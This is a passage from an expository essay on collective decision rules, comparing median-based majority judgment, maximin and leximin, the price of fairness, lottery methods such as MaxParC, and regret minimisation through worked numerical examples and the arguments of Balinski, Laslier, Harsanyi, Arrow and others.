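Balinski also argues that grades are not satisfaction scores. When Jacques Chirac defeated Jean-Marie Le Pen in the 2002 French presidential election, left-wing voters were very satisfied with the result, although many might have graded Chirac, a conservative, only Fair or Poor. Satisfaction with a result depends on the alternatives, whereas a grade is meant to measure a candidate's merit. This is a reasonable defence of majority judgment against criticism from welfare economics. It also means that the method's success in elections would not be a reason for a group to maximise median satisfaction.

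### Resistance to outliers

The statistical case for the median is that a few extreme values cannot distort it. If 50 out of 101 measurements are wrong, the median still lies within the range of the other 51, while a single wrong measurement can move the mean by any amount. Balinski credits the idea of using the median for democratic decisions to Francis Galton, who studied guesses of an ox's weight in 1907. Galton complained that the mean gives "voting power to 'cranks' in proportion to their crankiness".

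Bassett and Persky (1999), in *Robust Voting*, developed this argument for elections in which voters rank the candidates. The Borda count orders candidates by their mean rank. Bassett and Persky use the median rank instead, so a few eccentric ballots have little effect and the result reflects majority opinion. They also show that, among methods that satisfy a majority condition, only median ranks are monotonic, meaning that extra support never hurts a candidate.

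Several American states and cities used a similar method, Bucklin voting, between about 1910 and 1930. Officials counted first-place rankings, then added second-place rankings, and so on until a candidate had been ranked by half the voters. Every place that adopted it later gave it up. Laslier reports that many voters named only one candidate and wonders whether majority judgment would have the same problem. Balinski replies that grading a dozen candidates is much easier than ranking them, so the history of Bucklin voting is weak evidence about majority judgment.

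The median's resistance to outliers is an advantage in measuring satisfaction only if extreme scores are likely to be errors or exaggerations. An ox has a true weight, so a wild guess about it is a mistake that the group should discount, but the friend who scores pepperoni 0 has made no mistake. Bassett and Persky recommend their method for assessing "the merits of alternatives", which is closer to guessing the ox's weight than to ordering the pizza. Whether medians discourage people from exaggerating is a separate question.

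The median can also be very sensitive to changes near the middle. Suppose one of the six majority members scores option B 0 instead of 7. B then has five scores of 0 and five of 7, so the lower middle score falls from 7 to 0 and the group switches to C. B's mean falls only from 4.2 to 3.5. If the median were taken as the point halfway between the two middle scores, B would still win with 3.5, but a second member making the same change would reduce that to 0 too. When a group splits into two blocs of similar size, its sorted scores have a large gap in the middle, and one or two people can move the median across it.

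A trimmed mean is less abrupt. It discards the same number of scores from the top and bottom and averages the rest. Diving competitions with seven judges do this by dropping the two highest and two lowest marks. In the original example, dropping one score from each end leaves A ahead of B, by 5 to 4.4. Dropping two from each end ties them at 4.7, and dropping three puts B ahead, by 5.25 to 4.

### A hundred voters against one

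Laslier uses examples to show that comparing medians can contradict the preferences of nearly all voters. In one, 101 voters give two candidates marks out of 20.

| Number of voters | Mark for A | Mark for B |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 11 |
| 50 | 9 | 0 |
| 1 | 9 | 10 |

Of the 101 voters, 100 prefer A by at least 9 marks each, and the other prefers B by one mark. The median is the 51st mark in order. A receives fifty 20s and fifty-one 9s, so its median is 9. B receives fifty 11s, fifty 0s and a 10 from the one voter who prefers it, so its median is 10 and it wins. A has the higher mean, at 14.4 against 5.5, and the higher minimum, at 9 against 0.

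The best-half interpretation explains the result. Fifty-one people rate B at least 10, but only fifty rate A that highly. The fifty people who rate B below 10 would be much more satisfied with A, but they are outside the best half under B, so their ratings of B are not counted.

Laslier takes another example from Warren Smith, who runs the Center for Range Voting. It is a stylised version of the 2000 American presidential election, again with marks out of 20.

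| Share of voters | Gore | Nader | Bush |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | 20 | 6 | 0 |
| 3% | 4 | 20 | 0 |
| 48% | 2 | 0 | 20 |

The medians are 4 for Gore, 6 for Nader and 0 for Bush, so Nader wins. Yet 97% of these voters prefer Gore to Nader, and Gore's mean of 10.9 is about three times Nader's 3.5. The result depends on Gore's supporters rating Nader slightly higher than Nader's supporters rate Gore.

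Balinski dismisses such cases as toy examples. With 101 voters, the single voter in the middle could set A's median anywhere from 9 to 20 and B's anywhere from 0 to 11, but Balinski says nothing like this has ever happened in practice. Real electorates do not fall into two or three blocs with identical marks. Balinski also notes that, with the marks in the 2000 example, Nader would beat Bush in a two-way vote, which is politically implausible. Nader would also win, with 52%, if voters approved every candidate they gave at least 6.

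These replies work best for large elections with a wide spread of opinion. Balinski reports that no experiment with about a hundred voters or more has ever found a gap in the middle of a candidate's grades. But families, committees and groups of friends are much smaller, and their scores can easily have such gaps.

### Two late guests

Laslier's next example is about such a group. Eleven friends use majority judgment to choose between two restaurants, but two are late, so only the other nine grade the restaurants. The table shows how many people gave each grade, with the median in bold.

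| | Excellent | Very good | Good | Quite good | Acceptable | Mediocre | To be rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, nine friends | 1 | 2 | 0 | **3** | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| B, nine friends | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | **2** | 1 | 2 |
| A, all eleven | 3 | 2 | 0 | **3** | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| B, all eleven | 0 | 4 | **2** | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The nine choose A, whose median grade is Quite good, over B, whose median is Acceptable. The two latecomers then grade A Excellent and B Very good. They also prefer A, but adding their grades makes B win. Two extra grades at the top move the middle of each column up by one place. A's median stays at Quite good because the next grade up is the same, while B's rises two steps to Good. Voting theorists call this the no-show paradox because the latecomers would have got a better result by not voting.

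Even guests with no preference can change the outcome. If both latecomers find the two restaurants Excellent, the group goes to B, but if they find both Acceptable, it goes to A. This also violates separability. Balinski defends this result by arguing that someone who thinks both options excellent holds a different opinion from someone who thinks both inadequate, and that a vote should reflect the difference.

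The same mechanism can reverse the result when groups merge. The Center for Range Voting gives an example with two districts of five voters. Candidate A has a higher median than B in each district, 7 against 6 in one and 3 against 2 in the other. When the ten ballots are counted together, B has the higher median, 5 against 4. This cannot happen under the average objective as long as everybody scores every candidate, because each candidate's combined total is the sum of their district totals.

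Balinski sees no paradox in the restaurant example, because all eleven friends agreed to follow the majority's opinion and that opinion changed when two more people gave theirs. The two guests also saw little difference between the restaurants. If they had graded A Good or better and B Acceptable or worse, A would have stayed ahead. Balinski adds that no voting method can both always elect the Condorcet winner and avoid the no-show paradox.

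Choosing by the mean avoids the no-show paradox, as Balinski acknowledges, but majority judgment does not. Balinski accepts the paradox because majority judgment is harder to manipulate and does not need equal steps between grades. He expects the paradox to be almost impossible in a large electorate, but it is a greater concern in a group of eleven.

### Median position and median satisfaction

Political scientists often picture voters and policies as points on a line from left to right, with each voter preferring the closest policy. The median position, which has half the voters on each side, beats every other point in a majority vote, because moving the policy away from it in either direction takes it further from at least half the voters. This result, the median voter theorem, is about the median of voters' positions. It does not show that maximising their median satisfaction produces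 moderate outcomes, and that objective can select a very different policy.

Laslier shows this with a line from 0 to 1. Suppose 49% of the voters are spread evenly over the left half and 51% over the right half. A voter's satisfaction is 10 minus ten times the distance between their position and the policy.

Start with average satisfaction. Moving the policy a small step to the right brings it closer to everyone on its right and takes it equally far from everyone on its left. The step therefore raises the average as long as more than half the voters are on the right. The best point has half the voters on each side, so it is the median position. The left half of the line holds 49% of the voters, and another 1% must come from the right half, where 51% of the voters occupy a length of 0.5. The median position is

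0.5 + 0.5 × (1/51) ≈ 0.51

Laslier writes that the best point for average satisfaction moves less than the median position when the electorate shifts to the right. This is correct if dissatisfaction grows with the square of distance, because the best point is then the mean position, 0.49 × 0.25 + 0.51 × 0.75 = 0.505. If dissatisfaction is proportional to distance, the best point is the median position.

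For the minimum objective, only the voters at the two ends matter, since one of them is always furthest from the policy. The lowest score is highest when the policy is at 0.5, equally far from both. The number of voters on each side makes no difference.

For the median objective, we need the point that has half the electorate within the shortest distance. This means finding the shortest stretch of line that contains half the voters and placing the policy in the middle of it. Voters are slightly denser on the right, so the shortest stretch lies entirely in the right half. Its length is

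0.5 × (50/51) ≈ 0.49

The stretch from 0.51 to 1 has this length, and its midpoint is about 0.755. Laslier gives this point, but the stretch can slide slightly left without leaving the right half, so every point from about 0.745 to 0.755 has the same median satisfaction. In effect, maximising median satisfaction means finding the most tightly packed half of the electorate and choosing the best compromise for its members.

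| Policy | Mean satisfaction | Median satisfaction | Minimum satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.50 | 7.50 | **5.00** |
| 0.51 | **7.50** | 7.50 | 4.90 |
| 0.755 | 6.89 | **7.55** | 2.45 |

The first two means differ only in the third decimal place. Moving from 0.51 to 0.755 raises the median by about 0.05 points, but the mean falls by 0.6 points and the minimum falls by half. In a direct vote between the two policies, the 62.5% of the electorate to the left of 0.632 would prefer 0.51. Laslier proved more generally in 2012 that, on a line, a majority rejects the point with the highest median satisfaction in favour of others that also raise the average.

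The outcome is also unstable. Balinski notes that if the electorate were perfectly balanced, every point from 0.25 to 0.75 would tie, because each would have half the voters within 0.25 of it. With 51% of the voters on the right, the best point is near 0.75, and with 51% on the left, it is near 0.25. A shift of two percentage points in the electorate can therefore move the policy across half the line. The same shift moves the median position only from 0.49 to 0.51.

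Balinski welcomes the tie because it allows candidates with a range of views to compete instead of crowding into the centre. He also considers the model far too simple, and there is good evidence for this. In an experiment during the 2002 French presidential election, 2,587 voters could approve as many of the 16 candidates as they liked. Balinski and Laraki calculate that a left–right line allows at most 137 different sincere ballots, but these voters cast 813 different ballots.

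That is a strong objection to describing French voters with a line, but a weaker defence of the median objective, which favours the most tightly packed half of the electorate in any number of dimensions. Whether this leads to an extreme policy depends on how voters' opinions are distributed. If opinion is densest in the centre and thins out evenly on both sides, the shortest stretch containing half the voters is also in the centre, and all three objectives choose the same point. If the electorate forms two camps, the median objective tends to favour the larger or more united one.

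### Polarised pairs

Balinski and Laraki accept that majority judgment can go against a majority, but they prove that it agrees with majority rule in contests between two polarised candidates. They call candidates A and B polarised if, whenever one voter grades A higher than another voter does, the first voter grades B no higher than the second.

With an odd number of voters, majority judgment and majority rule agree on a polarised pair because the voters can be lined up so that their grades for A fall from left to right and their grades for B rise. The person in the middle gives the median grade for both candidates. If this person prefers A, so does everyone to the left, because they grade A at least as high and B no higher. Together they form a majority. Balinski and Laraki also prove that, among methods that meet certain basic conditions, only majority judgment always agrees with majority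 rule on polarised pairs. The theorem applies to large electorates, where ties are rare, and requires enough grades for voters to express all their preferences.

The theorem applies to the ten-person example. The minority scores A higher than the majority does and B lower, so A and B are polarised. C is polarised with both because everybody gives it the same score. The median objective therefore agrees with majority rule on every pair, so B, which has the highest median, is also the Condorcet winner.

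None of Laslier's examples meets the condition, so the theorem, though correct, does not apply to them. In the group of 101, fifty voters give both candidates higher marks than another fifty do. In the 2000 example, Gore's supporters give both Gore and Nader higher marks than Bush's supporters do. The late guests grade both restaurants higher than most of their friends do. On the line, a voter at 0.5 is closer to both 0.51 and 0.755 than a voter at 0 is.

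Balinski and Laraki say that completely polarised pairs are rare in practice, although large parts of an electorate can be polarised. In the 2012 poll, they identify a polarised part containing 47% of all ballots when Hollande is compared with his main rival, Nicolas Sarkozy, and 73% when Le Pen is compared with the far-left candidate Philippe Poutou.

### When an intense minority wins

Balinski and Laraki also present majority judgment as an answer to Dahl's intensity problem, because it sometimes lets a minority with strong feelings win. They give an example with seven voters.

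| Voter | Grade for A | Grade for B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Good | Fair |
| 2 | Very Good | Good |
| 3 | Fair | Poor |
| 4 | Poor | To Reject |
| 5 | Fair | Excellent |
| 6 | Poor | Very Good |
| 7 | To Reject | Very Good |

Voters 1 to 4 each prefer A by one grade, while voters 5 to 7 prefer B by three or four grades. A wins a majority vote, but B has the higher median grade (Good, compared with Fair for A).

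They find a larger example in the 2012 poll. At every level of the grading scale, more voters gave Hollande that grade or better than gave it to Sarkozy. Yet the same grade totals could have come from an electorate in which 60% slightly preferred Sarkozy, 26% strongly preferred Hollande, and the rest rejected both. Majority rule would then have elected Sarkozy, while majority judgment and the average would have elected Hollande, since both favour a candidate whose grades are better at every level.

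But the intense minority often loses. In another of Balinski and Laraki's examples, three voters grade A Excellent and B Poor, while four grade A Fair and B Good. The three voters place the options four grades apart and the four place them only one apart, but B wins by a median of Good to Fair. The pair is polarised, so majority judgment must side with the majority. Balinski and Laraki concede that this seems to be a typical case of what Dahl had in mind. The choice between A and B in the ten-person example has the same form. The failure is more extreme in Laslier's group of 101, where a single voter with a weak preference defeats a hundred voters with strong ones.

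A small change to the example with seven voters shows that strength of feeling does not determine the winner. Suppose voters 1 to 4 all grade A Good and B Fair, and the other voters' grades stay the same. Every voter still prefers the same candidate by the same number of grades as before, but A's median is now Good and B's is Fair, so A wins. If we count each grade as one point, with 0 for To Reject, B's total is 6 points higher than A's in both versions.

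## Raising the minimum and reducing the largest dissatisfaction

In the ten-person example, the minimum objective selects option C, whose lowest score is 3, compared with 2 for A and 0 for B. Unlike the median objective, it always accounts for severe dissatisfaction, but only the lowest score under each option affects the result.

### One person's score

Suppose one member of the majority gives C a score of 1 instead of 3. C's minimum is now lower than A's, so the group switches to A, although the other nine people's scores have not changed. Because one score can change the result, a person can also easily block an option by giving it a false low score.

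The person who settles the choice may have very little at stake. Arrow (1973), in *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice*, describes somebody who gets little pleasure from anything, and who may well be the worst off and so determine what happens to everyone while barely benefiting. If this person joined the ten and scored A 0.2 and both B and C 0.1, the lowest scores would be 0.2 for A, 0 for B and 0.1 for C. The group would switch from C to A because this person scored A 0.1 points higher than C.

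Options score worse on this objective as the group grows, partly because a larger group is more likely to include someone who hates any given option. If each person independently has a 5% chance of scoring an option 0, the chance that at least one person does is 40% in a group of ten and over 99% in a group of a hundred. In a large group, most options then have a minimum at or near 0, and the choice depends on small differences among a few very dissatisfied people.

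In a larger group, more people can also lose for one person's benefit. Suppose one option gives a single person 3 points and everybody else 10, while another gives everybody 3.1. The minimum objective selects the second. In a group of ten, nine people lose 6.9 points each so that one person can gain 0.1, and in a group of a thousand, 999 people lose that much for the same gain.

### Leximin

The plain minimum objective is indifferent between options with the same lowest score, however much they differ for everybody else. Leximin, which Amartya Sen introduced in 1970, settles these ties by the second-lowest score, then the third-lowest, and so on. Here are three options for a group of three:

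| Option | Sorted scores | Total |
|---|---|---|
| P | 2, 3, 9 | 14 |
| Q | 2, 4, 4 | 10 |
| R | 2.1, 2.1, 2.1 | 6.3 |

The plain minimum objective ranks R first and treats P and Q as equal. Leximin also ranks R first, but it puts Q ahead of P because Q's second-lowest score is 4 and P's is 3. The comparison stops there, so P's 9 has no effect on their order.

Leximin satisfies the Pareto condition because, if one option is better than another for one person and worse for nobody, its sorted scores are higher in at least one position and lower in none. However, it still gives absolute priority to the worst-off. Under leximin, taking 5 points from somebody with 9 to give 0.1 to somebody with 2 is an improvement, even though the other 4.9 points benefit nobody.

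### The price of fairness

Option C has a total score of 30, while A has 52. A group that chooses C therefore gives up 22 points, or 42% of the highest attainable total. This share is the price of fairness:

price of fairness = (highest total − total under the fairer rule) / highest total

The percentage depends on where the scale starts. If the same scores ran from 10 to 20, the totals would be 152 and 130, and the loss would be only 14%.

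In *The Price of Fairness*, Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2011) introduced this measure and asked how large it can be. One of their motivating examples was air traffic, where delays cost American passenger airlines about $10 billion in the year to September 2008. Researchers had designed schedules that would greatly reduce the total, but most remain unused, apparently because some airlines would lose out.

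They proved that, in a group of n people, raising the minimum can cost at most

1 − 4n/(n + 1)²

of the highest total. This is 11% for two people, 44% for five, 67% for ten and 96% for a hundred.

The result mainly assumes that everybody has the same highest attainable score and that the set of attainable outcomes is convex. Convexity means that if two outcomes are possible, so is any mixture of them, such as the outcome halfway between. Money and other divisible resources often allow this, as do lotteries if the scores are expected scores. The set must also include its boundary, so that the best outcomes are attainable.

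To derive the formula, we scale the scores so that each person's highest attainable score is 1, and we let φ be the highest minimum score that the group can reach. By convexity, we can give each person's score a weight so that the weights add up to 1 and no attainable outcome has a weighted total above φ. Since each person could reach a score of 1, no weight is above φ.

The highest possible total comes from spending φ on the people with the lowest prices. The prices of the people left out add up to 1 − φ. None of these prices exceeds φ, so the group leaves out at least (1 − φ)/φ people, counting fractions. The total is then at most n − (1 − φ)/φ, which equals n + 1 − 1/φ. Under the minimum objective everybody has at least φ, so the total is at least nφ. The share of the highest total that the group keeps is therefore at least

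nφ / (n + 1 − 1/φ)

This is smallest when φ = 2/(n + 1), where it equals 4n/(n + 1)².

The worst case arises when about half the group is much more expensive to satisfy than the rest. Suppose ten people share a budget. The first five each need a tenth of it to reach 10 points, the second five each need all of it, and smaller amounts buy proportionally fewer points. The highest possible total is 55 points, reached by giving each of the first five 10 points and spending the remaining half of the budget on 5 points for one of the others. Maximizing the minimum gives everybody 1.82 points and spends almost all the money on the second five. The total falls to 18.2, a loss of 67%, which is exactly the bound.

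Bertsimas and colleagues show that realistic problems can also reach the bound. In a communication network with three links in a row, three users each need a different link and two users need all three. Giving all the capacity to the single-link users produces a total of 3 units. If all five users have equal rates, each gets a third of a unit and the total is 5/3, a loss of 44%.

Without convexity, the loss can be close to 100% even for two people. Suppose the only options are to give one person 10 points and the other 0, or to give each person 0.1. The minimum objective selects the second option and loses 98% of the total. The bound also does not apply when a group must pick exactly one of A, B and C, because the group cannot mix them.

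When people's highest attainable scores differ, Bertsimas and colleagues divide each person's score by that person's highest attainable score and maximise the lowest of these shares. This is no longer the same as maximising the lowest score. Their bound on the loss in total satisfaction is usually too high. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* gives the exact worst case for every combination of highest scores. With four people who can reach 10 and six who can reach 7, as in the ten-person example, the older bound is 73% and the exact worst case is 71%. Across all combinations, the loss can approach 1 − 1/n, or 90% for ten people. This happens when one person can gain a great deal and the others almost nothing, because giving everybody a tenth of their own best result then keeps only about a tenth of the total.

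That case is even worse with unadjusted scores. Suppose spending the whole budget on one person would give them 10 points, while spending it all on any one of the other nine would give that person only 0.1. Equalising the ten scores would give each person about 0.01 points, and the total would be 99% below the highest possible.

### Harsanyi's and Arrow's objections

Rawls defended the principle by imagining people who must agree on the basic rules of their society without knowing what position they will occupy. He argued that they would judge each set of rules by the worst position in it. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, accepts the thought experiment, which resembles his own about an impartial observer, but calls it irrational to judge the rules this way.

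In his best-known example, somebody in New York must choose between a tedious, badly paid job there and an excellent one in Chicago. Taking the Chicago job means catching a plane, which might crash. Somebody who considers only the worst possible result must refuse it, however good the job and however small the risk of a crash, and by the same reasoning could never cross a street.

Harsanyi argues that people who choose this way are in effect treating the worst result as almost certain. In the ten-person example, an observer who maximises the expected score would choose C over A only if they were pessimistic enough to put their chance of joining the majority above 87.5%, but the majority is only 60% of the group.

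Rawls replied that extreme caution is reasonable because a whole life is at stake, and that people in this position have no basis for assigning probabilities. Harsanyi answers that people cannot avoid probabilities. If you must choose between receiving $100 if a candidate wins and receiving $100 if the candidate loses, your choice shows which outcome you think is at least as likely as the other. Such a choice can reveal a probability, but it doesn't follow that everyone must treat all social positions as equally likely. Harsanyi also justifies equal chances by arguing that they give everyone's interests the same weight. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, therefore sees the disagreement as one between moral ideals, not a technical dispute about decisions under uncertainty.

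Harsanyi's other examples are about distribution. In one, a doctor has enough antibiotic for only one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would gain only a few months. Harsanyi says under Rawls's principle the cancer patient gets the drug, because that patient is less fortunate.

Harsanyi's conclusion does not follow if the group compares final outcomes. Suppose dying now scores 0, a few more months score 1 and a full recovery scores 10. Whichever patient gets the drug, the other scores 0, so the minimums are equal. Under leximin, the healthier patient then gets the drug, because 10 is higher than 1. Harsanyi's conclusion requires a further assumption, such as that dying now is worse for the patient who also has cancer.

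Harsanyi's next example is more damaging to the minimum objective. A society has spare resources to help one of two people. It can teach advanced mathematics to someone with exceptional talent and a passion for the subject, or give someone with a severe learning disability training that would bring only a trivial improvement. If the second person is worse off either way, the minimum objective favours the training. Harsanyi adds that the principle would require society to fund an extremely expensive treatment with a very slight benefit for the worst-off person, however many others had to give up higher education to pay for it.

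Arrow raises a similar objection. Some medical procedures might keep people barely alive, with little satisfaction, at a cost that would reduce the rest of the population to poverty. The minimum objective would require these procedures as long as nobody else ended up worse off than the patients.

According to Harsanyi, Rawls defended this priority for the worst-off with Kant's principle that people must be treated as ends and not merely as means. On this view, passing over the worst-off because someone else would benefit more treats them merely as means. Harsanyi replies that denying people a resource they had no prior right to does not treat them merely as means. If it did, so would denying someone an education for the sake of another person's tiny benefit. Arrow makes the same point about talent, which Rawls wanted the more able to use for the less able. These replies undermine the argument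 from Kant, but a society could still have other reasons to put the worst-off first.

### Levelling down

Another common objection to egalitarian rules is that they can favour levelling down, which means making better-off people worse off without benefiting anybody. Suppose an option gives four people 3 points each and six people 9 points each. Lowering the six higher scores to 3 would make everybody equal without helping anyone.

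A rule that minimises the gap between the highest and lowest scores ranks this cut as an improvement. It would also rank giving all ten people 2 points as an improvement. The plain minimum objective ranks the cut as equally good, because the lowest score stays at 3, and ranks giving everyone 2 points as worse. It therefore never ranks levelling down as an improvement, but sometimes permits it. Leximin always ranks levelling down as worse because it satisfies the Pareto condition.

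Six people gain a point each if C is chosen over A, so the choice is not levelling down. The objection to C is that the minority loses 28 points so that these six can gain 6 in total. Leximin provides no answer to this objection, which is much closer to Harsanyi's and Arrow's than to the levelling-down objection.

### Basic institutions and a guaranteed minimum

As Arrow explains, Rawls meant his principle to apply to a society's institutions, not to separate decisions such as choosing a restaurant or allocating a dose of antibiotic. This restriction is reasonable because institutions such as the tax system shape people's whole lives, and most people cannot easily leave them. A bad evening at a restaurant does much less harm, and the person who had it may get to choose next time. However, the restriction does not fully answer the objection about expensive treatment, because a public health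 system is an institution and needs a rule for what to fund.

Because Rawls compared people's basic goods rather than their satisfaction, his version also deals with the person who enjoys almost nothing. In Arrow's example, one person is content with water and soy flour while another is desperate without old clarets and plovers' eggs, yet they count as equally well off if their incomes are equal. But Arrow points out that a haemophiliac who needs about $4,000 of treatment a year is worse off than a healthy person with the same income. Adding health to the list of basic goods would help, but then somebody has to decide how much income a given amount of health is worth.

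Rawls answered directly that the extreme cases would not occur. He assumed that societies are "close-knit", so that when the better-off do better, the worst-off do too. Arrow says this looks clearly false, since a government can cut welfare payments and taxes on high incomes at the same time. He adds that if everyone's satisfaction did rise together, the minimum and average objectives would recommend the same policies.

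Arrow does describe one situation in which a society becomes close-knit. If taxes on productive people rise far enough, those people work so much less that the revenue available for the poor falls. Further tax increases then harm both groups. The minimum objective does not require equal incomes, because it justifies raising taxes only while the worst-off benefit.

A guaranteed minimum is a more modest way to protect people. The group sets a floor, rejects any option that would leave somebody below it, and chooses from the rest using another objective. With a floor of 2 and the average objective, the ten people reject B and choose A. With a floor of 2.5, only C remains.

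People who did not know their future position would have good reason to want a guaranteed minimum. Arrow notes that anyone with some aversion to uncertainty would agree to insurance in which the more successful share with the less successful. That argument supports protection against very bad results, but not unlimited sacrifice by others to raise the worst-off person's satisfaction from 6 to 6.1.

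A floor, or minimum acceptable score for each person, works best when low scores represent serious harm, such as pain or hunger. It would rule out pepperoni if one friend cannot eat it, but a mild dislike of mushrooms would not determine the order. One person can still block an option, but only if it would leave them below the floor. The group still has to choose the floor, and may find that no option meets it. A floor of 4 rules out A, B and C.

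### Lotteries and taking turns

A group that cannot find a good compromise can sometimes create one by mixing two one-sided options. Suppose the ten people choose A with probability p and B otherwise. Each member of the minority has an expected score of 10p, and each member of the majority has

2p + 7(1 − p) = 7 − 5p

The two are equal when 15p = 7, so p is 7/15, or about 47%. Everyone then has an expected score of 4.67, compared with 3 under C. The expected total is 46.7, so the price of fairness falls from 42% to 10%.

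The group could instead follow Bertsimas and colleagues and give everyone the same share of their own best score. This raises the probability of A to 7/12, and the expected scores are 5.8 for the minority and 4.1 for the majority. The loss is 8%, far below the worst case of 71%.

If the group faces the same choice repeatedly, it can achieve the same result without chance by taking turns. Over fifteen decisions, it could choose A seven times and B eight times. Each minority member would get 7 × 10 = 70 points and each majority member would get 7 × 2 + 8 × 7 = 70. Choosing C every time would give everybody only 45.

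This works only if the group plans ahead. If it chose whatever made the lowest running total highest after each decision, it would choose C every time. After one decision, the lowest total is 3 with C, 2 with A and 0 with B. C leaves everyone level, so the comparison is the same at every later step. Looking two decisions ahead solves the problem, since A followed by B gives the minority 10 and the majority 9, while choosing C twice gives everybody 6.

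Taking turns also requires people to stay in the group, and it assumes that a good result later makes up for a bad one now. That assumption may hold for choosing films, but it fails when a decision seriously harms somebody.

### Fair chances and fair results

A single draw of the lottery over A and B leaves either six people with 2 points or four people with 0. The lowest actual score is 2 with probability 7/15 and 0 otherwise, an average of 0.93, while C guarantees a lowest score of 3. A group therefore chooses the lottery if it maximises the lowest expected score, but C if it maximises the expected value of the lowest actual score.

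Supporters of the lottery can say that everyone prefers it before the draw, so choosing C would give all ten people a worse prospect to prevent an inequality they were all willing to risk. Supporters of C can reply that having had a fair chance does not feed the minority if they end up with nothing.

The claim that everyone prefers the lottery depends on what the scores mean. If they measure contentment, a cautious person may value a certain 3 above a 47% chance of 10. If we represent this caution by taking the square root of each score, the lottery is worth 1.48 to a minority member and C is worth 1.73, so the minority would prefer C. Raising the probability of A to 60% makes the lottery worth about 1.9 to members of both blocs, and everyone again prefers it to C. In this example, caution changes the best odds, but there is still a case for a lottery.

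The case for fair chances is strongest when decisions are frequent and the stakes are low, because luck then tends to even out. When a single decision would be disastrous for the losers, a guaranteed floor protects people better than a fair draw. A group can combine the two by removing any option that would leave someone below the floor, then holding a lottery among the rest.

### Voting methods that use chance

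The simplest lottery draws one ballot at random and follows it. If voters are honest, A wins with probability 40% and B with probability 60%, so the minority expects 4 points and the majority 5. Everyone does better on average than under C. The method gives each bloc power in proportion to its size, but voters have no reason to name a compromise.

*Fair and efficient collective decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus* (Heitzig and Simmons, 2021) studies two methods that keep this proportional power and reward compromise. In one of them, the Nash Lottery, voters rate each option from 0 to 100, and the method sets the winning probabilities to maximize the product of all voters' expected ratings. With the scores in the example, A has a 56% chance of winning and B has 44%, which gives expected scores of 5.6 and 4.2.

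Their second method, MaxParC (short for Maximal Partial Consensus), treats ratings as conditional promises. A voter who rates an option 30 approves it if fewer than 30% of voters do not. A rating of 0 means the voter never approves the option, and 100 means they always do. After working out who approves what, the method draws one ballot. The winner is the option with the most approvals among those that this voter approves.

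Suppose the group adds a compromise worth 6 points to everybody. Each voter rates their favourite 100, the compromise 5 and everything else 0. Nobody refuses the compromise, so all ten approve it and it is certain to win. If one voter rated the compromise 0 instead, 10% of the group would refuse it and the other nine approvals would lapse. The draw would again be between A and B, and the voter would expect only 4 or 5 points instead of 6. Option C cannot serve as the compromise because everybody expects more than 3 points from the draw.

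Heitzig and Simmons compared ten voting methods in more than 2.5 million simulated decisions. They measured satisfaction on a scale where 0% means a voter's least-liked option is certain to win and 100% means their favourite is.

| Method | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|
| Plurality, approval, score voting and instant runoff | About 67% |
| A simple Condorcet method, Nash Lottery and MaxParC | About 61% |
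| Random ballot and two earlier consensus lotteries | About 57% |

MaxParC achieved 91% of the satisfaction of the best methods that do not use chance. It also relied less on chance than the Nash Lottery did, giving the most likely winner an average probability of 65% rather than 53%.

In more than three quarters of the decisions, the gap in satisfaction between the average voter and the worst-off voter under score voting was at least seven times the average satisfaction lost by switching to MaxParC. Heitzig and Simmons conclude that the loss from choosing a fairer method is small compared with the inequality that majority methods cause. But this comparison does not show how much of the gap MaxParC closes. In two of their models of voters' preferences, the worst-off were only slightly more satisfied under the proportional methods than under the majority methods.

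These satisfaction figures also describe expected results before a draw. Heitzig and Simmons interpret them as long-run results for groups that make many decisions, and they mainly recommend the methods for everyday choices. They acknowledge that anyone who refuses to compromise always has a small chance of getting an extreme option, so the group has to exclude options that violate basic rights. The voters were simulated, and real people might dislike leaving decisions to chance.

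### How extra options change the largest regret

Minimising the largest regret is another way to protect the most dissatisfied person, but it measures dissatisfaction by how far an outcome falls short of each person's best available option. In the original example it selects A, where the largest regret is 5. Suppose option D is added, worth 10 to each majority member and 0 to each minority member. The majority's best available score rises from 7 to 10, which adds 3 points to each majority member's regret under every existing option.

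| Option | Regret without D, minority / majority | Largest | Regret with D, minority / majority | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 / 5 | **5** | 0 / 8 | 8 |
| B | 10 / 0 | 10 | 10 / 3 | 10 |
| C | 7 / 4 | 7 | 7 / 7 | **7** |
| D | – | – | 10 / 0 | 10 |

Adding D to the list makes the group switch from A to C, even though nobody's scores for A or C have changed.

The new option can change the group's choice without broad support. If it were worth 10 to one majority member and 0 to the other nine people, that member's regret would be 8 under A and 7 under C, and the group would still switch to C. Whoever draws up the list can therefore influence the result by adding options that have no chance of winning.

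With the average, median and minimum objectives, a new option can win but cannot reverse the order of the existing options, because each option's value depends only on its own scores. Minimising total regret also preserves this order, because a new option that raises somebody's best score adds the same amount to every existing option's total regret.

One argument for letting unchosen options matter is that people judge what they get by what they could have had, and losing a chance at 10 may hurt more than losing a chance at 7. But regret can fall without anybody becoming more satisfied. If B were removed from the original list, the majority's best score would drop from 7 to 3 and their regret under A from 5 to 1, but they would still have only 2 points.

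The economist Haruo Imai used a condition that limits this dependence. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* explains that, under this condition, removing unchosen options must not affect the result unless it changes somebody's highest attainable score. The regret rule meets the condition, so adding or removing an unchosen option can cause a reversal only if it changes somebody's best score. A group can reduce the risk by agreeing on a list of realistic options before anyone scores them. It can also measure everyone's dissatisfaction from the top of the scale, which amounts to using the minimum objective and leads it to choose C with or without D.

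## Comparing satisfaction between people

Measuring everyone's dissatisfaction from the top of the scale makes sense only if a 10 means the same thing to everybody, but people may use the scale differently. One person might give a 7 to anything pleasant, while another saves it for rare treats. Comparing one person's score, or change in score, with another's is called an interpersonal comparison, and each objective relies on a different kind.

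Maximizing average satisfaction requires differences in satisfaction to be comparable between people. Weighing the minority's gains from A against the majority's losses assumes that a one-point change represents the same change in satisfaction for everyone. The result doesn't depend on who was better off to begin with.

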